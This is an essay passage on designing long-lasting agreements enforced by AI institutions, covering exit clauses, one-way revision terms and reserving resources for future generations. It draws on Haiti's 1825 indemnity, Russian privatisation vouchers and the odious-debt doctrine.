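Independent advice would have helped some Russians understand what their vouchers might later be worth. In Anthropic's marketplace, employees whose agents got worse deals mostly didn't notice, which suggests people may need advice even when they feel satisfied. Forethought also considers letting people make early deals only if they pass a demanding test of understanding. Such a test would be controversial and might exclude people with good reasons to sign.

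Advice wouldn't have helped a family that understood its voucher but needed food. A loan would have been more useful, as would emergency support combined with a rule that nobody could sell a voucher for several years. Haiti's government already knew that the indemnity was enormous, so it needed protection from the French navy rather than advice.

Delaying every deal until all sides understand it perfectly isn't a good answer either, because deals that insure against losing a race have to be made before anyone knows who will win.

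### Can an exit work in only one direction?

An exit clause broad enough to free a weak party from unfair terms may also let a strong party abandon fair ones. Suppose the space agreement lets either state withdraw if the terms become "grossly unfair". Once dominant, the strong state could argue that 10 units a year was far too much to pay for neutrality it no longer needed. The parties might instead allow only the weaker state to withdraw on these grounds.

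Under the classic form of odious debt, a proposed doctrine in international law, a state may refuse to repay a loan if a despotic government borrowed the money, the population didn't benefit, and the lender had reason to know this. The doctrine is close to a one-way exit because only the borrower can use it. But no tribunal has relied on it to cancel a loan, and it doesn't fit Haiti's debt well, because the main wrong was France's coercion rather than the character of Haiti's government.

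Oosterlinck and colleagues see no good reason for the doctrine to require a despot. They attribute its narrow scope partly to the influence of officials and academics from former imperial powers. Exit clauses in AI treaties could be too narrow for a similar reason, because strong states will probably help write them.

Letting only the weak party leave a deal also makes its promises less valuable to the strong party. If borrowers could always refuse to repay, lenders would charge more or stop lending. Similarly, if a weak state could rejoin a rival alliance whenever it liked, the strong state might still pay it year by year to stay neutral, but wouldn't promise it a permanent share in return for a promise that the weak state could withdraw next month.

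It is also unclear which side counts as weak. In the example of two sides sharing a resource, side B is weak today but will be able to dictate terms next year. If the right to exit belongs to whichever side was weaker at signing, B can use it next year to abandon the 66% deal and gain 5.8, which would recreate the original commitment problem. If the right belongs to whichever side is weaker at the time, A will hold it next year but have no reason to use it, because leaving would reduce what A has from 6.6 to 0.8.

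The strong side could also force the weak side to leave an agreement that protects it. For example, it might threaten a weak state with a cyberattack unless that state "voluntarily" withdrew. The enforcer could delay every withdrawal to give the weak state time to change its mind, but it would still need to recognise the threat.

A one-way exit is therefore most useful when the weak party still has burdensome obligations and the enforcer can confirm that it is weak. Haiti would have met both conditions. The weak state in the space agreement needs a different protection because it is waiting for payments that it would lose by leaving.

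For such a state, a clause that allows revisions only in its favour may work better. Suppose the strong state is willing to pay an average of 10 a year. It could pay 9, with a 20% chance that a tribunal later adds 5 because the original terms were unfair. Its average payment is still 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10. The weak state accepts slightly less at first in return for protection. The strong state can't use the clause to pay less than 9, but it knows it will never have to pay more than 14.

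### People who never signed

The 1825 decree granted independence to the "present inhabitants" of Haiti. Critics at the time noticed that it didn't mention their successors, who nevertheless inherited the debt. Under international law, a state's obligations usually survive a change of government, so a person born a century after the agreement could still be paying for it. If an AI-run institution upheld a deal for a million years, the deal would bind 40,000 generations of 25 years each, and only the first could have taken part in the negotiations.

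People who don't yet exist can't refuse an offer or threaten to leave, so a deal can benefit everyone who signs it by shifting burdens onto future people. If the signatories value a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit today, they value 100 units in fifty years at only about half a unit today. They would gain by trading those 100 units for one unit today, even though the people alive in fifty years might strongly object.

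The AI systems that run the enforcer may also have interests. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that repeatedly resetting a human mind would be a severe ethical problem, and that AI systems could matter morally too. It may be possible to design AI systems that resetting doesn't harm, but an institution that mistreated its AI systems could keep doing so for as long as it lasted.

The signatories could appoint a representative for future people, but nobody can ask future people what they want or whether they approve of the representative. A simpler protection is to leave some resources undivided. In the race for 10,000 units, suppose two powers with even odds each take 2,500 and reserve the other 5,000 for people not yet born. If they value resources logarithmically, each values this deal at 3.4, an even split of everything at 3.7, and racing at 2. They would keep about 82% of what they would gain over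 racing by splitting everything.

The founders could also extend the deal in stages. They might first make it hold for a few decades, then extend it only after more people had lived under it and been able to vote on it. This would leave more decisions to later generations, but also give a strong party more chances to weaken their protections.

An enforcer would also have to protect the reserve from the powers that created it. They might later agree to divide it between themselves, and an enforcer that served only the signatories would allow this because both had consented. To prevent that, the powers would have to make the terms protecting the reserve impossible to change, even by mutual consent.
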